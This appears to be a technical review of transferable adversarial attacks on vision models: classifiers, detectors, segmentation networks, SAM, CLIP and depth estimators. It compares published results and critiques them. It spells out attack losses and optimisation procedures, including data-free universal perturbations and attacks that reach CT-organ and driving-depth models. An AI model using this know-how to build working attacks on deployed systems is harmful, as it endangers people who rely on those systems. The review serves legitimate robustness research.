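Zhang and colleagues tested BIA against dispersion reduction and SSP as baselines. The table gives average accuracy after each attack, with a perturbation budget of 10 and 100 steps of size 4. Before any attack, average accuracy is 90.85% for the nine fine-grained victims and 85.42% for the four small-image victims.

| Surrogate | Fine-grained: PGD | Fine-grained: DR | Fine-grained: SSP | Small images: PGD | Small images: DR | Small images: SSP |
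|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.30% | 86.25% | 66.49% | 74.16% | 69.34% | 67.23% |
| VGG-19 | 84.40% | 85.74% | 67.65% | 74.11% | 68.51% | 68.16% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.81% | 83.25% | 66.51% | 77.75% | 73.10% | 70.80% |
| DenseNet-169 | 84.06% | 80.84% | 48.65% | 76.81% | 72.72% | 70.87% |

On the fine-grained victim models, dispersion reduction lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and did worse than plain PGD with three of the four surrogates. SSP lowered it by 23 to 42 points. Attacking a middle layer is therefore not enough by itself, and the result also depends heavily on which change in that layer's features the loss rewards.

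Dispersion reduction transferred poorly, and it was also weak on its own surrogate. It left VGG-16 with 20.95% accuracy on ImageNet, while PGD left it with 2.49% and SSP with 0.95%. This is the expected result if flattening lowers the scores of right and wrong classes together. The effect is probably stronger for bird species than for CIFAR's classes, because a classifier has to tell the species apart using much the same activations, and flattening would reduce the evidence for all of them at once. This would also help explain the better results on detectors, which can miss an object without confusing it with anything, but no one has tested this explanation directly.

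The two sets of experiments also used different budgets, 16 for Lu and colleagues and 10 for Zhang and colleagues, and feature attacks can be very sensitive to the budget, as NRD's results on RetinaNet show. The optimiser may matter too. Jia and colleagues used Adam, while the later paper's algorithm subtracts the gradient directly and its settings give a step size of 4, so another team's implementation might not be equivalent. Neither difference explains why SSP did so much better than dispersion reduction at the same budget, but a weak implementation could account for some of the gap.

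### Raising the spread works too

If flattening harmed networks because it left them with featureless activations, then increasing the spread should do less damage. The 2021 paper *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* tested this with the loss

$$\eta\cdot g\big(f^k(x)\big)-g\big(f^k(x')\big)$$

which the attack minimises, so the standard deviation of the altered image's activations goes up. The factor $\eta$, set to 2, is meant to control how far. As written, though, the first term depends only on the original image, so it has no effect on the gradient, and the attack simply raises the spread as much as it can.

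The experiments used ImageNet surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16, and COCO victim models for detection and segmentation. Amplification outperformed reduction in most set-ups, by margins that ranged from slight to substantial and were largest on the segmentation network DeepLab. Both beat three older classification attacks, but the comparison did not include stronger ones such as TI-DIM.

This result is hard to reconcile with the linear argument. Doubling the four activations in the example doubles the head's score, so amplification should make a correct prediction more secure. The paper suggests instead that the later layers cannot extract anything meaningful from activations far outside the usual range. It also points out that some channels in a layer tend to rise when others fall, which makes them hard to pull to a common value but easy to push further apart. On this explanation, the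 size of the change matters more than its direction, which would also explain why a plain feature distance works well.

The argument for feature losses depends on victim networks having general-purpose early layers. The same paper cites work by Barni and colleagues on image forensics networks, which learn to detect manipulated pictures and do not start from an ImageNet backbone. Perturbations transferred poorly between these networks even when both performed the same task, and worst when both the architecture and the training data differed.

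## Do perturbations made on classifiers mislead detectors and segmentation networks?

Perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier can mislead detectors and segmentation networks, but published results range from no visible effect to the loss of more than 90% of a detector's score. The size of the perturbation and how closely the attack fits it to one network seem to explain most of that range. Attacks also work much better when the classifier and the target network share a backbone.

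### From a backbone to boxes and pixel labels

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, runs its backbone once over the whole image to produce a grid of activations. A small network then proposes boxes that may contain an object. For each box, the head resizes the activations under it to a fixed grid and outputs a score for every class and a correction to the box's edges. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 skip the proposals and score a dense, fixed set of boxes. A fully convolutional segmentation network (FCN) turns the classifier's last layers into a coarse map of class scores, which it enlarges to the size of the image.

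A perturbation made on a classifier can be weaker against a detector. Detectors usually enlarge their input, and the interpolation smooths out fine patterns. Each box's class scores also depend on a different part of the image, so a pattern that works only as a whole may fail.

The number of possible boxes also makes detectors harder to attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) point out that an image with $K$ pixels has $K$ labels to attack in segmentation but on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes in detection. They also found that attacking only the original boxes can fail, because the detector may propose new boxes on the changed image and classify those correctly.

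### Classifier perturbations with no visible effect

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, generated perturbations on the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used two targeted attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small overall perturbation, and one untargeted attack, DeepFool. When they ran the altered images through Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, they saw no discernible difference in the output.

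Gurbaxani and Mishra argue that detectors destroy the perturbation because they classify the contents of boxes, which effectively crops the image. One perturbation made ResNet-50 label a photograph of a retriever "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing a single row of pixels lowered the confidence to 50.25%, and removing a little more brought back a dog label, as did rotating the image by one degree.

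This explanation does not fit the tested detectors well. Faster R-CNN crops the activations after the backbone has processed the whole perturbed image, and RetinaNet has no separate cropping stage. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations hardly transferred to anything. The "tennis ball" image made on ResNet-50 failed even on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, which classified it as a retriever.

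The evidence is also limited. Gurbaxani and Mishra say they evaluate detectors by intersection-over-union, but they report only example images and no scores. They also say an image-captioning network gave identical captions before and after the attack, although in one example "throwing a baseball" became "swinging a bat at a ball". Their result shows that some classifier perturbations leave detectors unharmed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

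### Attacking the detector or segmentation network directly

Xie and colleagues did not use classifiers as surrogates. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), computes the perturbation on a detector or segmentation network, treating every box or pixel as a separate classification. For each such item $t_n$ with correct class $l_n$, the attacker picks a random wrong class $l'_n$ and minimises

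$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n}(x+\delta,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x+\delta,t_n)\big]$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. Each step uses only the items that the network still labels correctly, and it changes no pixel value by more than 0.5. The attack stops when no correct labels remain, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation. To cover boxes that the detector might propose later, Xie and colleagues loosened its non-maximum suppression, which raised the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image.

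DAG perturbations computed from a network's own gradients lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.14 to 5.92, and the mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) of an FCN with the same backbone from 65.49 to 4.09. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its values but destroys the pattern, and the scores barely changed (to 68.68 and 65.47).

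The table gives their transfer results, with mAP scores for detectors and mIoU scores for segmentation networks. The detectors are Faster R-CNN models unless labeled otherwise. R-FCN is also a detector, and DeepLab is a segmentation network. ZFNet is a smaller, older backbone than VGG-16.

| Surrogate | Victim | What differs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet detector | ZFNet detector | Training images, with overlap | 58.70 | 13.14 |
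| ZFNet detector | ZFNet detector | Training images, no overlap | 58.70 | 30.41 |
| ZFNet detector | VGG-16 detector | Backbone | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| VGG-16 detector | R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Backbone and design | 78.06 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 FCN | DeepLab, VGG-16 | Design | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| VGG-16 FCN | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | Backbone and design | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| VGG-16 detector | VGG-16 FCN | Task | 54.87 | 43.06 |
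| VGG-16 FCN | VGG-16 detector | Task | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| ZFNet detector | VGG-16 FCN | Task and backbone | 54.87 | 51.94 |

In the strongest transfer between ZFNet detectors, the victim's score fell from 58.70 to 13.14, but the surrogate's training set included all of the victim's training images. When the two detectors were trained on separate images, the victim still scored 30.41 under attack.

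The attack transferred better across tasks than across backbones. Perturbations made on either the VGG-16 detector or the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the other's score by about 12 points, while perturbations made on a ZFNet detector lowered a VGG-16 detector's score by only 3. This supports the idea that tasks share weaknesses through the backbone, since both VGG-16 networks probably started from ImageNet weights. It is weaker evidence about classifier perturbations, because both surrogates had already learned a task that requires locating objects.

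Xie and colleagues also added together perturbations made on different networks. The sum of four perturbations, made on two detectors and two segmentation networks, fooled all four networks. It also lowered the mAP of R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80.20 to 64.52, while the best single perturbation lowered it to 73.86. The comparison covers only 110 images, and some of the gain may come from the sum being larger than any single perturbation.

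### A segmentation attack that rarely transferred

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, varying only the random starting weights. They used DAG and another attack, Houdini, to make each network output a label map in the shape of Hello Kitty. The attacked network gave at least 96% of pixels the intended label, but the other two rarely output the shape.

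Attacks did transfer between classifiers built on the same architectures, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to segmentation itself. They suggest that each network uses the surroundings of a pixel differently. But the classifiers are not a close comparison, because they learned MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, and a targeted attack on a ten-class classifier has to control only one label, while the Hello Kitty target specifies a label for every pixel.

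The measure is also strict, because it scores how closely the victim's output matches the intended picture. An image that ruined the victim's segmentation without drawing Hello Kitty would count as a failure. Xie and colleagues instead measured the loss of correct labels, and found that perturbations made on one VGG-16 FCN lowered the mIoU of another, trained on slightly different data, from 67.09 to 16.36. The two results are compatible because the first concerns control over the output and the second only damage to it.

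Xiao and colleagues give better evidence than Gurbaxani and Mishra that cropping matters. They cut two overlapping patches of 512 by 512 pixels from a street scene, ran the network on each, and compared the labels where the patches overlapped. The labels mostly agreed for unaltered scenes and disagreed for perturbed ones. With five or more pairs of patches, this check separated perturbed from unaltered Cityscapes images almost perfectly, even when the attacker knew about it and attacked random patches as well. The cropping happens before the backbone here, unlike in Faster R-CNN, so the perturbation loses its context.

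### Size, loss and backbone

DAG has no fixed budget, but the average perturbation sizes that Xie et al. report work out at only about 0.2 to 0.4 per pixel value (root mean square) on the 0–255 scale. The classifier perturbations that badly damaged detectors in the experiments of Lu et al. and Naseer et al. had budgets of 8 or 16. Perturbations in the DAG experiments may therefore have transferred weakly between backbones because DAG stops enlarging a perturbation as soon as it fools the surrogate.

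Gurbaxani and Mishra set the budget for the fast gradient sign method to 0.3 without giving the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that would be a very large change, equivalent to about 77 on a 0 to 255 scale. If they ran from 0 to 255, it would be invisible. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are both designed to find small changes, so their perturbations have little extra strength that could help fool another network.

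Attacks that used a classification loss did severe damage in Lu and colleagues' tests, so such a loss alone does not explain the negative results. But those attacks only had to push the classifier away from the right answer. Two of Gurbaxani and Mishra's three attacks, and all the attacks Xiao and colleagues tested for transfer, aimed at a chosen output, and attacks of that kind usually transfer less well.

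In the DAG experiments, perturbations caused a loss of 12 points or more when the networks shared a backbone and 3 points when they did not. A shared backbone was not enough for transfer in Gurbaxani and Mishra's experiments, where the surrogates and the detectors both included ResNet-50. It was also not necessary at a budget of 16, where perturbations made on VGG-16 damaged detectors with quite different backbones.

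### Detectors as surrogates for other detectors

Later attacks on detectors often go back to using detectors as surrogates, several at once. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) minimised a weighted sum of the losses of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then tested the perturbations on six other detectors, including the transformer-based DETR. All eight were trained on the same COCO images, so the experiment tests transfer between architectures but not between datasets or tasks.

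The attack tries to make a detector give one object a chosen label that does not occur in the image, such as "table" for a bird. Detectors may use an object's surroundings as evidence, so Cai and colleagues also try to change the labels of other objects, or make the detector report objects that are not there, to make the chosen label more plausible. They choose these additional labels based on how often pairs of classes appear together in training photographs. For example, chairs often appear with tables, so the attack may also try to have a second bird labeled "chair".

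The attack starts without helpers, queries the victim, and adds one helper at a time until it succeeds or has no helpers left. It makes at most six queries per image, and uses them only to decide when to stop. The table gives the share of images on which the victim predicted the chosen label in roughly the right place, averaged over the six detectors. Each row covers 500 images with two to six objects.

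| Images | Budget | No helpers | Random helpers | Plausible helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| PASCAL VOC | 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO | 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO | 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

Cai and colleagues attribute an average gain of more than 10 points to context, but random helpers provide about half to four fifths of that gain, and plausible ones add only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Part of the improvement comes from trying more often, as with the ten-try scores on birds and cars. The attack with helpers has several versions of each image and succeeds if any of them works, while the attack without helpers has only one.

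Even so, these rates are fairly high for a targeted attack, and they rise steadily with the budget. They vary a lot between victim models. On COCO at a budget of 10, plausible helpers fooled Deformable DETR on 27.8% of images and the original DETR on 10.8%. The follow-up *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) uses no queries and targets detectors that explicitly check whether the objects in a scene belong together.

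### Segment Anything and the models built on it

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object a user points to. It has a large image encoder, a small encoder for the user's prompt, and a small decoder that draws the outline. Developers often adapt SAM for a specific task by adjusting the image encoder and training a new decoder. As a result, many private models are built on an encoder that anyone can download.

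Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, used the public encoder as the surrogate. Their victims segment organs in CT scans, shadows, and camouflaged objects. The attacker knows neither the victim's task nor its training data, and pushes the encoder's output for the altered image away from its output for the original. Their method, UMI-GRAT, adds two things to this feature distance. It starts from a universal pattern learned on 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SAM's own training set, and it uses a different loss:

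$$L_{GR}=\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} r_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

$\Delta_i$ is the change that the perturbation causes in the output of the encoder's $i$-th block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and each $r_i$ is a random number. Adapting the encoder changes its blocks in ways the attacker can't know, so the gradient direction on the public encoder is somewhat wrong for the victim. The random mixture of earlier blocks is meant to keep the perturbation from relying on one exact path through the network.

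The table shows results for attacks with a budget of 10 and ten steps. The attacks lower the Dice score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true organ. They also raise the shadow model's error rate and lower the structural similarity score for camouflaged objects on the COD10K dataset. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image during the attack, and ILPD works on intermediate activations.

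| Attack | CT organs, Dice | Shadows, error rate | Camouflaged objects, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

For camouflaged objects, which appear in ordinary photographs, the older attacks did nearly as well as the new one. The new loss matters when the victim's images look very different from SAM's. On CT scans, adding only the new loss to MI-FGSM lowered the result from 40.83 to 6.34, while adding only the universal starting pattern lowered it to 37.54. Xia and colleagues report no noise baseline, but noise could not explain a gap between attacks with the same budget.

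These victims' developers adapted the surrogate's encoder with LoRA or adapters, which add small trainable modules and usually leave the original weights unchanged. The attacker therefore has most of the victim's encoder, and the result mainly measures the risk of building on a public backbone. Transfer is much stronger here than between the VGG-16 networks in the DAG experiments, where both developers had retrained the backbone for their own task and the perturbations were far smaller.

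*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tests perturbations made on SAM against several variants. HQ-SAM, whose architecture is close to the original, has a similar pattern of weakness, while the lightweight MobileSAM keeps higher scores under strong attacks. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) presents VeSCA, another attack that needs only SAM's encoder. VeSCA models a region of perturbations that should harm both SAM and models derived from it, then samples from that region. The paper reports a 12.7% improvement over earlier methods across three kinds of derived model and five datasets. *TranSegPGD* (2023) instead transfers perturbations to SAM from an ordinary segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone.

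### CLIP and the detectors derived from it

Perturbations do not always transfer between models whose backbones have the same origin. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied the original CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector whose backbone comes from CLIP. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone, and all attacks had a budget of 8. They tested CLIP on matching photographs with captions. Recall@1 is the share of photographs for which the top-ranked caption is correct.

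| Attack | Models that supply gradients | DenseCLIP, mAP | CLIP, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| PGD | CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| PGD | DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Joint loss | Both | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| MT-AdvCLIP | Both | 5.1 | 0.24 |

Each single-model attack wiped out its surrogate's score but had little effect on the other model. The perturbation made on CLIP cut the detector's score by 15%, and the one made on the detector cut CLIP's by 9%. Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that perturbations from detection and segmentation often transfer better than those from coarser tasks, but in this comparison the CLIP perturbation transferred slightly better.

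It is unclear why this transfer is so much weaker than SAM's. DenseCLIP's training may have changed the inherited weights more than LoRA or adapters changed SAM's. These attacks also raised a task loss instead of directly disturbing the encoder's activations, and matching captions and finding boxes may depend on different parts of the backbone's output.

MT-AdvCLIP attacks the detector with a perturbation budget of 6, then adds a perturbation of up to 2 against CLIP. It damages both models badly, which shows that one small perturbation can defeat two related models at once. However, the attack uses gradients from both models, so it does not show transfer to a model the attacker cannot inspect.

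The order of the two steps matters. When Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP first with the same split, the detector lost 98.0% of its score and CLIP only 14.5%. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, among which the detector's gradients tend to dominate. The size of the advantage is less certain, because they report that MT-AdvCLIP removes 78.8% of the detector's score in one comparison and 89.8% in another with the same settings.

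## How little data does the attacker need?

An attacker who can inspect a trained network needs few images, and sometimes none. At a budget of 10, patterns computed without any photographs changed the labels of 30% to 86% of images across six ImageNet classifiers, compared with 8% to 13% for random noise. However, each pattern was computed from the same network it fooled, and a network trained on 1.2 million photographs holds a great deal of information about them. Success rates usually fall when the pattern is used against a different network, and there is much less evidence for attacks that use no trained network.

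### Universal patterns from fewer images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their universal patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class. A pattern made for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the label on more than 30% of unseen photographs, compared with 78.9% for the full 10,000. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another method that reaches fairly high fooling rates with a small number of images. It uses singular vectors of a network's Jacobian matrices, which record how each activation responds to each pixel value.

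The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also works less well with images from another dataset. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) ran it on Places-205, a scene dataset, to attack ImageNet classifiers. The fooling rate was 28.2% on GoogLeNet and 73.1% on CaffeNet, an AlexNet variant, compared with published rates of 78.9% and 93.3% for ImageNet images.

### Maximising activations without images

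Mopuri and Garg's own method does not optimise on images at all. It feeds the pattern $\delta$ to the network by itself, as if it were a picture, and minimises

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \bar l_i(\delta)$$

where $\bar l_i(\delta)$ is the mean activation at layer $i$, taken after the network has set negative values to zero, and $K$ is the number of layers. Minimising this loss makes all the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. Mopuri and Garg reasoned that a pattern with this effect would also trigger many false responses when added to a real picture, and that the errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

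The product keeps a single layer from dominating. If one layer has a mean activation of 1 and another has 100, doubling either of them lowers the loss by the same amount, $\log 2$. With a plain sum, doubling the second would lower the loss 100 times as much as doubling the first.

The optimisation works as follows:

1. It starts from random values between −10 and 10.
2. It runs the pattern through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
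3. It updates the pattern and clips it to the budget. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Every 300 steps it halves the pattern, because values stuck at the limit can no longer grow.
5. It stops when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images stops improving.

The last step means that the attack does use some images, though only to decide when to stop.

The patterns fooled the networks they were computed for on 43.6% (VGG-19) to 81.6% (VGG-F, a small network) of ImageNet's validation images, and fooled other ImageNet networks on an average of 41.3%. Each pattern took about one to two minutes to compute on the three networks that Mopuri and Garg timed, compared with one to four hours for the original algorithm.

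They also tested ImageNet patterns on networks of almost the same design trained on Places-205, so that the surrogate and victim were trained on different datasets. They reported only the size of the change in fooling rate between the two victims.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool, ImageNet victim | Change on Places-205 | Pattern from ImageNet images, ImageNet victim | Change on Places-205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
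| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 18.6 points | 93.3% | 30.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 4.0 points | 78.3% | 18.9 points |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 78.9% | 24.5 points |

Mopuri and Garg concluded from the smaller changes in fooling rate that their patterns transfer far better across data. But if all the changes are drops, as their discussion implies, the patterns made from images still fooled the Places-205 versions of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet more often. The image-based patterns would have fooling rates of about 59% on VGG-16 and 54% on GoogLeNet, compared with 43% and 50% for Mopuri and Garg's patterns. The rates on CaffeNet would be almost the same.

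### Adding noise or real images to the optimisation

*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) developed the method into GD-UAP. GD-UAP replaces each layer's mean activation with the Euclidean norm of its activations, and halves the pattern's values only when the share of pixel values at the limit has almost stopped growing. To decide when to stop, it uses 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset, such as Pascal VOC for an ImageNet classifier.

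GD-UAP can also correct a mismatch in the earlier method. During optimisation the network receives values between −10 and 10, but in an attack the pattern is added to a picture with values up to 255. With a "range prior", the attacker adds the pattern to random noise $d$ before each pass:

$$-\sum_{d}\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\big\|l_i(d+\delta)\big\|_2$$

The noise has the same average pixel value as the training images, and 99.9% of its values lie between 0 and 255. Generating it requires almost no knowledge of the victim's data. A "data prior" replaces the noise with real training images.

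The table gives fooling rates at a budget of 10, with each pattern tested on the network it came from. The last column repeats the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Network | Random noise | GD-UAP, no prior | Range prior | Data prior | Universal pattern, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
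| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

The noise is uniform between −10 and 10, so it is somewhat weaker than a pattern with many values at the limit, but this cannot explain such large gaps. The range prior added about 12 points on average, and real images added about 24. Without either, GD-UAP did slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on both VGG networks, so its advantage there comes from the priors, not the new objective.

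The deeper networks were harder to fool without data. On ResNet-152, the pattern GD-UAP made on that same network with the range prior had a fooling rate of 37.3%, while patterns made on VGG-F and CaffeNet reached 40.7% and 38.6%, so inspecting the victim gave the attacker no advantage in this case. But averaged over all pairs of different networks, the fooling rate was 45.1%, compared with 69.2% when the surrogate was also the victim.

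Mopuri and colleagues measured how far the patterns shifted the input to VGG-16's final layer, relative to that input's normal size. The shift was 0.0006 for random noise, 0.87 for GD-UAP without a prior, 1.14 with the range prior and 3.17 with the data prior. The fooling rates rise in the same order, which fits the idea that false responses build up through the network.

### The same objective for segmentation and depth

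The objective needs no labels, so GD-UAP can run unchanged on networks for other tasks. The table shows the mIoU scores of four segmentation networks on Pascal VOC images before and after an attack with the range prior.

| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet backbone | 46.2 | 45.7 | 10.4 |
| FCN, VGG-16 backbone | 65.5 | 64.3 | 39.1 |
| DeepLab, VGG-16 backbone | 62.1 | 61.1 | 35.4 |
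| DeepLab, ResNet-101 backbone | 74.9 | 73.4 | 58.7 |

Real images helped further when they suited the task. About 65% of the pixels in the training images are background, so Mopuri and colleagues selected 2,833 that are less than half background. Optimising the perturbation on these lowered the score of the FCN with a VGG-16 backbone to 28.1.

The GD-UAP paper also notes that even its patterns made without any prior lowered mIoU more than the perturbations that Xie and colleagues transferred to the two DeepLab networks. That comparison favours GD-UAP because it had access to the victims' weights, while Xie and colleagues transferred much smaller perturbations from another network.

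The depth experiments used Monodepth, a network that estimates the distance to every pixel from a single photograph, on driving scenes. The table gives two of the measures for the version with a ResNet-50 backbone. Accuracy is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is close enough to the true depth, and squared error gives extra weight to large errors.

| Input | Accuracy | Squared relative error |
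|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.829 | 1.15 |
| Random noise | 0.827 | 1.16 |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 0.688 | 1.81 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 0.460 | 3.29 |
| GD-UAP, data prior | 0.708 | 10.28 |
| Average training depth for every pixel | 0.638 | 4.83 |

The range-prior attack caused errors at more pixels, while the data-prior attack caused much larger errors at fewer pixels, for example by making the network miss nearby objects altogether. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the measure. The range-prior attack made the network less accurate than a constant guess, except in the version with a VGG backbone, whose accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.658.

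The same method worked on three tasks, but Mopuri and colleagues computed a new perturbation on each victim model, so these results do not show cross-task transfer.

### Unrelated photographs with a different loss

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found that optimising on photographs from another dataset can work, despite the poor results with Places-205 images. They argue that a universal perturbation dominates the class scores so strongly that the image beneath it acts as noise. If so, almost any varied set of images should be enough.

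Their attack is targeted. It picks a class $t$ and minimises the following loss, averaged over pictures $x$ from the unrelated set:

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} C_i(x+\delta)-C_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $C_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The loss stops falling once class $t$ leads every other class by the margin $\kappa$, so pictures that already succeed no longer influence the pattern. Only the score for $t$ supplies gradients, and the other scores serve as a reference. The attack runs for 1,000 steps with 32 pictures each, so it uses at most 32,000 pictures, and it needs no labels for them.

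At a budget of 10, averaged over eight target classes, patterns made from ImageNet images changed GoogLeNet's label on 77.7% of ImageNet test images and produced the chosen class on 59.9%. Patterns made from COCO, Pascal VOC or Places365 images changed the label on 76.4% to 76.8% and produced the chosen class on 58.9% to 60.0%. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well.

The failure with Places-205 images therefore came largely from the older algorithm, which searches for the smallest extra change that alters each picture's current label. That change may depend heavily on the picture. Pushing every picture towards the same class keeps the objective the same whatever the pictures show.

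With COCO images, the attack fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of images and ResNet-152 on 79.9%, compared with 63.1% and 37.3% for GD-UAP with its range prior. However, Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe their untargeted measure as the share of images misclassified. Taken literally, that would include images the network already got wrong, and would overstate the attack's advantage.

Most of the advantage disappears when the victim network has a different architecture. The table gives untargeted fooling rates for patterns from three methods, all against ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10. The last column is for patterns aimed at the class "sea lion".

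| Surrogate | Victim | 10,000 ImageNet images | GD-UAP, range prior | COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 78.3% | 63.1% | 93.6% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 73.1% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | 56.5% | 46.6% | 41.3% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 47.0% | 27.8% | 55.1% |

A perturbation optimised on VGG-16 with COCO images transferred to ResNet-152 no better than one optimised with noise, although it was far stronger on VGG-16 itself. The older algorithm with ImageNet images transferred best in three of the four pairs of networks with unrelated designs. The researchers obtained their networks separately, so small differences in the table mean little.

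Control over the predicted label hardly transferred. The VGG-16 pattern made VGG-19 classify 13.7% of images as "sea lion", but between unrelated architectures the rate never exceeded 1.7%. In all of these tests, both the surrogate and the victim were trained on ImageNet, so this is data-only cross-domain transfer.

### One pattern for many versions of CLIP

The attack in *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses many images and many surrogate models. It makes one pass through ImageNet and draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP models to produce a single pattern with a budget of 12.

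The pattern minimises the similarity between an encoder's output for the altered picture and its output for the original, averaged over the encoders in use at that step. To save computation, X-Transfer picks a few encoders from the pool at each step, namely those with the highest value of

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between altered and original pictures as measured by encoder $i$, $n_i$ is how often the attack has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. A high $R_i$ means the pattern has not yet fooled encoder $i$. The square root grows while an encoder goes unchosen, so the attack occasionally returns to it.

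The size of the encoder pool matters more than the rule for selecting from it. A pattern made on one encoder lowered the victims' classification accuracy by 48.4% on average. Selecting at random from 16 encoders increased the drop to 66.9%, and using the selection rule increased it to 69.2%. Using one encoder per step came close to the best result and took 0.3 GPU days, compared with 8.0 for using all 16 at every step.

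The nine victims were other CLIP models. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name whose text representation matches it best, so the same model can sort pictures into digits, cars or foods without retraining. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the victims, so a fall from 80% to 40% accuracy counts as 50%. The GD-UAP pattern comes from an ImageNet ResNet-152.

| Test images | GD-UAP | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 |
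|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.9% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.4% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | 66.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Food | 42.9% | 49.9% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 22.9% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| STL-10 | 18.7% | 19.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Scenes | 20.2% | 27.6% | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| Average | 40.7% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 75.6% |

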